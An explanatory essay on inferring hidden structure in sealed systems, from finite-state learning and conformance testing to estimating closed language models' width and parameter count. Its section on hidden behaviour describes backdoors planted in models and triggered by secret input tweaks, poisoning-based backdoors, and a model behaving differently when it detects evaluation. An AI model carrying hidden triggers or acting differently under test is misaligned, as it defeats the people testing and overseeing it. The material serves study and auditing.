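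Moore imagined a sealed machine with buttons, a display and a finite number of internal states. A state is whatever in the machine's past still affects its future behaviour. A turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person walking through locks it again.

Even with a full diagram of a machine, an experimenter can't always determine its starting state from a single run of button presses. Moore gave an example with four states, in which the display reads 1 in state D and 0 in A, B and C. The left button takes both A and C to D, while the right button takes both A and B to C. If the machine started in A, pressing left first makes it impossible to tell afterwards whether it started in A or C, and pressing right first makes it impossible to tell whether it started in A or B. An experimenter who could return the machine to its starting state could identify that state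 by trying one button, resetting the machine, and trying the other.

An experimenter without the diagram is worse off, because Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some different machine would have given the same readings. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that this is because a machine can match the expected behaviour for exactly as many inputs as the longest test contains, then depart from it at the next one.

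The experimenter therefore has to assume a limit on the number of states. Moore showed that, given such a limit, the experimenter can identify any machine that can get from each of its states to every other, but the number of presses needed may grow exponentially with the number of states. Moore's example was a combination lock. Every wrong code produces the same reading, so the experimenter learns almost nothing from each failure and may have to try every code.

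### Angluin's algorithm

Three decades later, Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed that a learner can avoid the exponential effort by asking two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks what output follows a given sequence of inputs. On a real device, the analyst answers this by resetting the device and trying the sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis about the machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the reply includes a counterexample, a sequence for which the machine and the hypothesis give different outputs. Angluin later proved that neither kind of query alone is enough for fast learning, as *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) recounts.

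Her algorithm, L*, organises the answers in an observation table. Each row is a sequence that takes the machine to some state, and each column is a further sequence to try from there. Rows with different entries must lead to different states, but when rows have the same entries, L* provisionally treats them as leading to the same state.

For example, a machine might have two buttons, a and b, and output 1 when a has been pressed an even number of times. Pressing b has no effect. The learner starts with the empty sequence, written ε, and then tries each button once. Pressing a produces a new output, so the learner records a new state and tries both buttons from there too.

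| Sequence | Output | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | This is the first state, "even" |
| a | 0 | This is a second state, "odd" |
| b | 1 | From "even", b leads back to "even" |
| aa | 1 | From "odd", a leads to "even" |
| ab | 0 | From "odd", b leads back to "odd" |

The learner now knows where each button leads from each state, so the table is what Angluin calls "closed". The hypothesis is a two-state machine, and the equivalence query confirms it. The whole run took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

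That machine was too simple to need a counterexample. Suppose instead that the box outputs 1 only when the number of a's is a multiple of four. The learner gets 1 for ε and b, and 0 for a, aa and ab. Since aa and ab give the same output as a, the learner guesses that all three lead to the same state, and that the output stays at 0 after the first a. The equivalence query returns the counterexample aaaa, which gives 1.

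The learner adds the counterexample and all its beginnings as rows. Both aa and aaa give 0, but one more a gives 0 after aa and 1 after aaa, so they must lead to different states, and the learner adds a column for "one more a". The rows a and aa still match, but pressing a from each now leads to rows that differ, so the learner adds another column for "two more a's".

| Row | Output now | After one more a | After two more a's |
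|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| aaa | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aaaa | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are four different patterns, and aaaa repeats the pattern of ε. The learner proposes a ring of four states, which is correct.

For a machine with *n* states, L* needs at most *n* equivalence queries. The survey *Model Learning* (2019) puts the number of membership queries on the order of *kmn*², where *k* is the number of possible inputs and *m* is the length of the longest counterexample. These bounds are low, but they hold only if someone can answer the equivalence queries.

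### Testing without an oracle

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a sealed box, so the analyst has to test the hypothesis by searching for an input sequence on which the box's output differs from the hypothesis's prediction. In the 1970s, Vasilevskii in the Soviet Union and Chow in the United States independently worked out how to choose a set of tests that, if the box passes them all, proves the hypothesis correct, provided the box has no more than an assumed number of states.

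*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the W-method, in which the analyst builds each test from three parts. The first takes the hypothesis to one of its states. The second is any sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, where *k* is the number of extra states the analyst allows for. The third is a sequence that distinguishes one state from another by the output. If the system has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis and passes every test, it will match the hypothesis on input sequences of any length.

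For the two-state hypothesis about even numbers, the opening pieces are ε and a. The display already distinguishes the two states, so the tests need no closing piece. With no extra states allowed, there are five tests, the same sequences as in the first table. Allowing one extra state raises the number to 11, ten raise it to 6,143, and 20 to about 6.3 million.

The learner's first hypothesis for the multiple-of-four box had two states, but the box has four. An analyst who allowed for only one extra state would run 11 tests, none longer than three inputs, and the box would pass them all. The tests include aaaa, the sequence that exposes the error, only when the analyst allows for two extra states.

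The total length of the tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states because those states might form a combination lock, where only one sequence of inputs leads to the misbehavior. The tests must therefore include every possible sequence. Each extra state can make the required sequence one input longer, which multiplies the number of possible sequences by the number of different inputs. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives a worst-case total length on the order of *p*^(*e*+1) × *n*³, for *p* inputs, *n* known states and *e* extra ones. With 14 inputs and six known states, that is about 3,000 inputs if the analyst allows for no extra states and 1.6 billion if he allows for five. At ten inputs a second, 1.6 billion would take about five years.

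Vaandrager and Melse object that analysts have no sensible basis for a low limit on the number of states, since adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double it. They instead assume that every state of the box lies within a few inputs of a state the analyst already knows how to reach. They prove that several standard sets of tests, including Vasilevskii and Chow's, catch every error in machines that meet this assumption, which are a much larger class. The result answers a challenge that Hennie, another pioneer of the field, set in 1964. It makes the same tests more convincing, but a lock with a long enough code still doesn't meet the assumption.

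### Bank cards and network protocols

Researchers have used this method on commercial devices. Aarts and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands learned models of Dutch, German, Swedish and British bank cards. Each card took between 855 and 1,696 queries. *Learned models of bank card protocols*, a page on the university's website, lists models with four to nine states. The model of a typical Maestro card has six states, 14 inputs and 84 transitions.

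The equipment was an ordinary card reader and, according to *Learning bankcard with a manual constructed mapper*, just over 300 lines of Java. The program, known as a mapper, translated the learner's abstract commands into the bytes that a card expects and simplified the card's replies. A mapper keeps the number of inputs small, which matters because in 2017 the method could handle fewer than about 100. It also limits what the model covers, since a card might respond differently to a command that the mapper never sends, and the learner can't discover this.

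The card models exposed no security problems. That is fairly weak evidence that the cards had none, and the researchers warn that the models "might be incorrect". Finding a flaw is much stronger evidence that one exists, because anyone can repeat the input sequence on the device. Chalupar and colleagues found one in the e.dentifier2, a reader that bank customers use to approve online payments. They built a Lego robot to press its keys and learned a four-state model that exposed the flaw. A newer version of the reader had three states and no such flaw.

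De Ruiter and Poll tested nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and found new security flaws in three. Their models had between 6 and 16 states. In the model of Java's implementation, two paths led to the exchange of data when there should have been only one. On the unexpected path, the two computers would treat the connection as secure while an eavesdropper could read and change what the client sent. After a critical update, the researchers learned a new model and confirmed that the problem was gone.

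Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues learned models of TCP, which carries most internet traffic, in Windows, Linux and FreeBSD, and found several departures from the published standard. They had to exclude behaviour that depended on timing, because L* requires the same inputs to produce the same outputs every time. Engineers at Philips who were replacing the control software for a medical imaging system learned a model of the old program and a model of the new one. By comparing the models, they found errors in both programs before installing the new one. An analyst can compare two versions of a closed system the same way, without a specification for either.

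### Fitting a family of equations

Many systems, such as the temperature of an oven or the pitch of an aircraft, vary continuously rather than moving between a few distinct states. Engineers learn how such systems behave through system identification, on which Lennart Ljung wrote the standard textbook. They choose a family of equations with unknown coefficients, feed the system a varied input, and look for the coefficients that minimize the prediction errors. They then test the fitted equation on data they didn't use to fit it.

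One of the simplest families is

*y*(next) = *a* × *y*(now) + *b* × *u*(now)

where *u* is the input and *y* the output. The engineer has only two numbers to find, so a few dozen measurements may be enough even if the instruments are noisy. He gets this economy by assuming the form of the answer. If the real system switches to different behaviour above some temperature, and the data never went that high, the equation will give no hint of it.

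The data may also fit more than one set of coefficients. Suppose the engineer holds the input at 1 and the output settles at 2. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the equation gives 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, it gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 = 2. Both sets fit exactly, and more readings at the same input would not show which is correct. If the engineer raises the input to 2, the next output will be 3 under the first set and 2.4 under the second. Ljung's textbook therefore covers at length how to choose inputs that vary enough to distinguish between such sets.

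Sometimes no input can distinguish between two possible sets of values for what is inside a closed system. A sealed electric oven with a power dial and a thermometer is one example.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dialled power that becomes heat | 100% | 50% |
| Heat needed to warm the oven by 1 °C | 10,000 joules | 5,000 joules |
| Heat lost each second per degree above room temperature | 20 joules | 10 joules |

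At a setting of 1,000 watts and a temperature 30 °C above the room's, the first oven gains 1,000 joules a second and loses 600. The remaining 400 joules warm it by 0.04 °C. The second oven gains 500 joules, loses 300 and also warms by 0.04 °C. The factor of two cancels at every setting and temperature, just as the SS-8's thrust and mass cancelled in its trajectory. As with Ashby's wheel and circuit, only a different kind of measurement could tell the two ovens apart.

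### What a run of clean tests proves

An analyst who can't test every input can test a random sample and use statistics to bound the failure rate. Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of the inputs it meets in use. The chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 300 tests the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

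Angluin used similar arithmetic to replace equivalence queries with batches of random sequences. The learner then gets a model that is probably approximately right instead of exactly right. To be 95% sure that the final model errs on no more than 1% of random sequences, the learner needs about 370 tests for the first hypothesis. Each later hypothesis needs about 70 more tests than the one before it, because each new hypothesis adds another chance for a wrong one to pass by luck.

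All these figures assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. Inputs in real use often have no fixed distribution. For example, a shop's card reader sends a bank card the usual commands in the usual order, but a thief's reader can send it anything.

Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger, even when the distribution is known. If a box misbehaves only after one six-digit code, an analyst who never repeats a code will need half a million tries on average to find it among the million possibilities. If he picks codes at random and may repeat them, the average is a million tries, and after 300,000 he still has about a 74% chance of not having found it. A twelve-digit code would take 500 billion tries on average without repeats, or about 16 years at a thousand a second. The analyst usually doesn't know how long the code is, or whether there is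 one.

A six-digit lock is far easier to open if it clicks at each correct digit, because each digit then takes at most ten tries and the whole code at most 60. How hard it is to find a hidden behaviour therefore depends less on how rare it is than on whether near misses look different from other failures.

### Behaviour hidden on purpose

The maker of a system can hide a behaviour in it so that inputs that nearly trigger the behaviour don't reveal it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The dishonest company leaves a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, in the model. The company can then use a secret key to make tiny changes to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank checks the model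 on past applications and finds it accurate, because applications with the right changes almost never occur by chance.

The researchers proved that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest maker can plant a backdoor in a model produced by any training procedure, and no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads outputs will allow the bank or anyone else to distinguish the altered model from the original. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers, since nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Mathematicians have not proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

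The theorem concerns what a maker could do, and is no evidence that any particular maker has done it. Ordinary testing still has some value because it shows the bank that the model handles ordinary applications well, but queries cannot assure the bank that the model contains nothing else.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that data poisoning, a common way of planting a backdoor, cannot give this degree of protection. The attacker adds examples to the training data that pair certain inputs with a chosen response. Kaneko argues that if training on these examples teaches the model when to misbehave, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single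 position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it was a cryptographically hard rule.

This is little help to an outsider. Kaneko's defender has access to the model's parameters and to examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, while a customer with only an API has neither. The result also concerns working out the rule once examples are available, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

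### Which limits matter for language models

Moore's four-state puzzle causes little trouble with a language model. Each API request normally starts fresh from the text the analyst sends, so the analyst can try one continuation, then return to the same point and try another. Features that carry information between conversations weaken this advantage, but the analyst can often turn them off.

The number of inputs is a much bigger obstacle. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and many models accept prompts hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The exact learning that works on bank cards is therefore infeasible. An analyst could write a mapper that reduces the inputs to perhaps a dozen types of request and the replies to "complies" or "refuses", and L* might then produce a readable diagram. The diagram would describe only those requests in the wording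 the mapper used, and a rephrased request might get a different reply.

When a system's answers are partly random, each entry in the observation table is a frequency instead of a 0 or 1, and the analyst has to estimate it by repeating the same query many times. Measuring a frequency near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 samples, and measuring it to within one point takes about 9,600. The learner also has to decide whether two rows really differ. With a 5% error rate, a thousand comparisons between identical rows would produce about 50 false differences, each of which could add a state that doesn't exist. Kocsis and colleagues have extended the W-method to nondeterministic machines, in which one input can lead to several states, but their tests still require a definite answer for each sequence, which a single sample from a language model does not provide.

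The 3/*n* rule handles randomness well because it treats each answer as one trial, but the bound it gives is loose for a popular service. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can put the failure rate below one in 1,000, which would still allow up to 100,000 failures a day in a service that answers 100 million prompts daily. The rule also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as customers' prompts, which is doubtful because testers write different prompts. If a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, a concern Kaplan raised about Anthropic's models, the rule does not hold, no matter how many tests the model passes.

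Rare triggers affect estimates of capability as well as searches for bad behaviour. An untried prompt may draw better performance from the model, so a test score is only a lower bound on what it can do. The analyst can often search for such a prompt step by step, because a somewhat better prompt tends to get a somewhat better score. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues describes the opposite extreme, in which the search gets no such feedback. It matters most to someone who has reason to distrust the developer, such as a government assessing a foreign model.

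System identification applies to language models better than L* does. Most language models belong to a known family, the transformer, and their last step is a linear calculation whose form outsiders know. An analyst who assumes that form can work out some of the network's dimensions, including its width, from its outputs, as "Estimating a language model's size from its answers" explains.

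## Estimating a language model's size from its answers

Outsiders have tried to estimate the size of closed language models from the probabilities an API reports, from how accurately a model answers questions about obscure facts, and from how well it has memorized famous books. The probabilities give the most exact results, but companies now reveal much less about them. The other two methods need only the text of the model's answers.

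### Width from output scores

A transformer turns each prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the length of that list is the network's width. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a width of 4,096, and LLaMA 65B has 8,192. To choose the next token, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. There are far more scores than numbers in the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, has about 100,000 tokens.

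A toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four words. Its weights are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "sun" and (2, −1) for "rain".

| Prompt | Hidden state | cat | dog | sun | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider who sees the scores but not the hidden states can still notice that row C equals row A plus twice row B. The row for any further prompt would also be a mixture of A and B, because two hidden numbers determine all four scores. The rank of a table is the largest number of rows that are not mixtures of one another. This table's rank is two, the same as the model's width.

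Two teams independently applied this to real models in 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried it on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Each new prompt added an independent row until they had 2,048, and then the rank stopped rising. Because of rounding errors, no row is an exact mixture of the others, so they looked for the point where the independent part of the data drops sharply. They found the width to within one on five of six open models. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768 but came out at 757, because the trained network in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

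No commercial API that the team knew of returned a full set of scores. OpenAI's API reported probabilities for the few likeliest tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the team used these two features to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they found widths of 1,024 for the model ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. Copying the whole last layer of ada and babbage, apart from an ambiguity that no query can resolve, cost less than $20. They also measured two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked them not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo figures. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

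A model's size depends on its number of layers and its vocabulary as well as its width. In an open model built like Llama 3 8B, each layer has about 13 × width² parameters, or 218 million at a width of 4,096. With 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the total is about 8 billion. With 64 layers, it would be 15 billion.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them of the problem. A developer could also make the method overestimate a model's width. The team showed this by adding dummy dimensions to GPT-2 Small, which made it appear 1,024 dimensions wide but barely changed its predictions. The same error can arise unintentionally. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that the rank overstates how many dimensions carry content when a network passes its information through a narrow nonlinear layer near the end.

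Finlayson and colleagues would have preferred companies to leave the leak unfixed. Each model has its own set of possible scores, so customers could have used the leak to check which model an API was running.

### What restricted interfaces still reveal

Most commercial APIs now report at most the probability of the token the model produced, and no longer let customers adjust scores. Ellis and colleagues showed in July 2026 that these probabilities still reveal the width, though far less precisely. Each answer fills in one cell of the score table. After a very large number of answers, some tokens have appeared under most of the prompts, and together they form a smaller table without gaps, whose rank again indicates the width.

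Across their 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was within 10% for twelve models, and exactly right for four of those. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was much too low because even the largest number of samples they took left the table too small.

They estimated depth, the number of layers, from timing. When a prompt is long, the delay before the first token of the answer is roughly proportional to depth × width × the square of the prompt's length. They fitted that relation on open models and solved it for the depth of each target. Because the parameter count depends on depth × width², an error in the width partly cancels. If the width comes out 23% too high, the depth comes out about 19% too low, and the parameter count is about 23% too high, compared with 51% if the depth were correct.

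Their parameter-count estimates were off by an average of 53% when the width was already known, and by about 65% when it had to be estimated. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, and they ran the models themselves, so they knew what hardware produced the delays. Each target model needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens, which would cost $100,000 to $1 million at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The study is better evidence that current APIs still leak information about model size than a practical way to measure a closed model that may have trillions of parameters.

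### Obscure facts

A model can sometimes reason its way to the answer to a physics problem it has never seen, but not to the year a small museum opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, is based on this difference. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and Li later revised it heavily.

Earlier experiments suggest that transformers store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a museum could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, storing the correct year takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. A model that stored 100 million such dates would therefore need at least 225 million parameters, even at 4 bits per parameter.

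Nobody can ask a model 100 million questions, and for a short test the bound is nearly useless. Li's test has 1,400 questions, and at 9 bits each, the answers would fit into a few thousand parameters. His estimates depend instead on the observation that larger models have learned more rare facts, which the web mentions only once or twice, while it repeats common facts thousands of times.

Li divided the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six models of increasing capability as landmarks. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest landmark that answers it correctly. He dropped questions that a weaker landmark got right and a stronger one got wrong, since these are often ambiguous.

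| Tier | First landmark to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year Hunan Normal University opened |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The year Lawrence Heritage State Park opened |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | The founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
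| 7 | None | The country that contains Tadekho Hill |

Another language model, GPT-5, wrote most of the easy questions. It can only write questions about facts it has learned, so Li took the hard ones from the database Wikidata and from records of scientific publications. In the three hardest tiers, 259 of the 600 questions name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. If they asked only for the field, a model could score well by guessing a popular one.

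A model's accuracy is its average score over the seven tiers. Li fits a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of size for open models, then uses the line to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy.

The line would be useless if newer models knew more facts than older models of the same size, just as they score higher on reasoning tests. Li checked this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy on his questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it rose by about 2 points a month. This is good evidence for using facts to estimate size, and the finding had also held up when outsiders tested the first version of the paper.

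### From 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, and the numbers spread quickly on social media. The fit behind them looked strong, with an R² of 0.917 across 89 open models, meaning that size accounted for about 92% of the variation in accuracy.

Two outside researchers then reran Li's code and found that it raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper said that it did not. Scores could be negative because, to discourage guessing, a wrong answer subtracted as many points as a right one added. Suppose a model gets 20 of a tier's 200 questions right and 100 wrong, and declines to answer the rest. Its score is (20 − 100)/200, or −40%, which the code would raise to zero.

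The floor mattered because small models guess wrongly much more often than large ones. Raising the small models' scores lifted their end of the line and flattened it, and on a flatter line a high score corresponds to a much larger model. The researchers also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the answer key. These included a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with someone else. Correcting both problems changed the estimates as follows.

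| Model | True size (billions) | April estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Undisclosed | 4,042 | 1,132 |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9,659 | 1,458 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 40,794 | 4,653 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures mean little in either column because it was the landmark for the sixth tier and so had answered that tier's questions correctly by definition.

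The corrected method fitted the open models less well. Removing the floor lowered R² to 0.815 and widened the 90% band from a factor of 3 in each direction to 5.7. One reader objected that the floor should not be called a mistake if it helps to predict known sizes, but a good fit on open models does not show that the method works for much larger ones. Li tried different penalties and sets of open models, with and without the floor, and his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion. He accepted the criticism and said that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His critics did not trust 1.5 trillion either, and presented it to show how much the estimate depended on the analyst's choices.

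### The revised estimates

The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* does not penalize wrong answers, so no tier can score below zero and the argument over the floor no longer applies. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions and fitted the line on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. R² is now 0.910.

To test the line, he left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and used it to estimate the missing model's size. The median fold error was 1.48×. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. Some errors were much larger. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model was estimated at about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

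These error rates are probably somewhat too low, because Li excluded from the reference set open models that refused unusually often or whose later training had damaged their recall. An analyst can make such exclusions when a model's true size is public, but may have no way to tell that a closed model should be excluded.

The revised line is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(*N*)

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 leaves 0.584, and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67. Ten to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700, so the central estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% band extends by a factor of 3.2 each way, from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. Li now reports such bands instead of relying on single figures. Claude Fable 5's runs from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.9 to 9.6 trillion.

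The bands are wide because small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in size. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy changes the size estimate by about 16%. The factor of 3.2 corresponds to only 8 points, and the way a model tends to answer can easily change its score by that much.

Even this band is too narrow for the largest models. The top of the line is based on only two open model families in the reference set, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 at about 1 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an unreliable reference point because its accuracy rises by 17 points when it reasons before answering, which makes the size estimate from Li's line twelve times as large for the same network.

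The line reaches 71.9% at 1 trillion parameters. Beyond that point, the estimate depends more and more on the slope, which is 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. The table shows how the estimate would change if the true slope above 1 trillion were a little lower or higher.

| Model | Accuracy | Slope of 12 | Slope of 15.9 | Slope of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 75.1% | 1.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
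| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 7.8 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 3.4 trillion |

The same uncertainty about the slope barely changes the size estimate for Opus 4.6, but it changes the estimate for GPT-5.5 more than twofold. There is also reason to expect the slope to change. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve, and the line is straight only because seven such curves overlap. The strongest models have almost nothing left to gain in the first four tiers, so any further rise in accuracy has to come from the last three.

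### Refusals, training data and experts

A model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On Li's line, those scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. But in the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had trained the newer model to be more cautious. Estimates for the Claude Opus series also fall, from 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li treats his figures for such models as lower bounds.

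Restoring a penalty for wrong answers would raise the size estimates for cautious models and lower them for models that guess. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer and the floor restored, GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion. R² on the open models barely changes, so the reference set can't show which scoring rule is right for closed models.

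How many questions a model can answer also depends on its training data. In a sample of 78 questions about places and institutions, views of the English Wikipedia page correlated strongly (0.77) with the number of models that answered correctly. Questions about when journals were founded were easier than the journals' fame would suggest, perhaps because bibliographies are full of publication dates. Training heavily on library catalogues could therefore make a model look larger than it is, while training more on code and computer-generated problems could make it look smaller. If the whole industry shifted towards code and computer-generated problems, estimates for new models would drift downwards, although Li's open models showed no such drift up to June 2026.

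Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, raises a similar doubt. It can change what the smaller model stores, though not how much it can store. A model that learned a larger one's answers to obscure questions would score above the line. Li names distillation as one reason models deviate from the line but doesn't measure its effect separately.

He does have a test for whether two models are related. Independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they have the same parameters and therefore the same size. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer on less than 10%, so an estimate of one model's size may not hold for the other.

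Models whose active parameters are only part of the total are usually mixtures of experts, networks divided into specialised parts. Any of the experts could store a given fact, so the test should reflect total parameters more than active ones. Among 41 open models of this kind, total parameters gave an R² of 0.67 and active parameters 0.41. Part of that gap is an artefact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range limits how much active parameters can explain. In the first version of the paper, the median fold error was 1.49× with total parameters and 1.69× with active ones. The distinction matters when comparing this estimate with one based on price or speed, which depend more on active parameters.

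### Memorised books

The next-word test in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* is more cautious. Ivica Nikolić of the National University of Singapore published the paper in May 2026. He used 37 texts, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. From each text, he took fragments at 100 random places for each of six lengths between 4 and 24 words. He worded each request for the next word in five ways and counted an answer as correct if any of the five succeeded.

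The method assumes that these texts appeared about equally often in every model's training data. Nikolić could not inspect that data but found indirect support. If one model does better on *Hamlet* than on *Moby Dick*, others usually do too. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the 37 texts was 0.91. For four obscure texts it was only 0.43, as expected if only some models had been trained on them.

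The test produces 444 accuracy figures for each model, some of them adjusted for how well the model predicts obscure texts. A standard technique, principal component analysis, combines them into the single index *z* that best separates the models. On 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, known as dense models, size in billions was close to

41.18 × *e*^(0.62*z*)

so each extra point on the index means a model about 86% larger. R² was 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the truth.

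A second test compares two models directly, using the average difference in their accuracy on each text. It treats each text as a single piece of evidence because a model trained on *Hamlet* unusually often will do well on it at every length. If neither model were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and checks how often the total is as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, it counts the more accurate model as larger. About 90% of these classifications were correct for the dense models.

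The formula comes from dense models and doesn't work directly for mixtures of experts, so Nikolić claims only a lower bound for them. This bound is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats, whichever is higher. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true size, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%.

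The bounds were often very loose. The bound for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, was 151 billion, or 86% of its size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion, it was only 111 billion, or 11%. Because the ratio varies so much between models, no fixed multiplier can turn these bounds into estimates.

Nikolić treated all 21 closed models as possible mixtures of experts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound, 433 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both had a bound of 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model available for comparison. GPT-5.3 Chat had a bound of 217 billion, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 each had a bound of 111 billion.

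The data do not support Nikolić's reading of those three identical figures as a sign that OpenAI had stopped making its models larger and was improving them in other ways. Four of the open mixture-of-experts models also got a bound of exactly 111 billion, and their true sizes ranged from 397 billion to 1 trillion. GPT-5.4 could be more than twice the size of GPT-4o and still get the same bound.

The test also requires the analyst to turn off the model's reasoning, because a model that can think before answering may recall more. That excluded OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models. A developer could make a model look smaller by training it to forget classic books or to refuse to continue them, but the lower bound would still hold.

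### Comparing the estimates

The table sets out what each method measures and how it performed on open models.

| Evidence | What it measures | Error on open models | What would fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full output scores (Carlini and colleagues) | Width | At most 1 on five of six models | Dummy dimensions |
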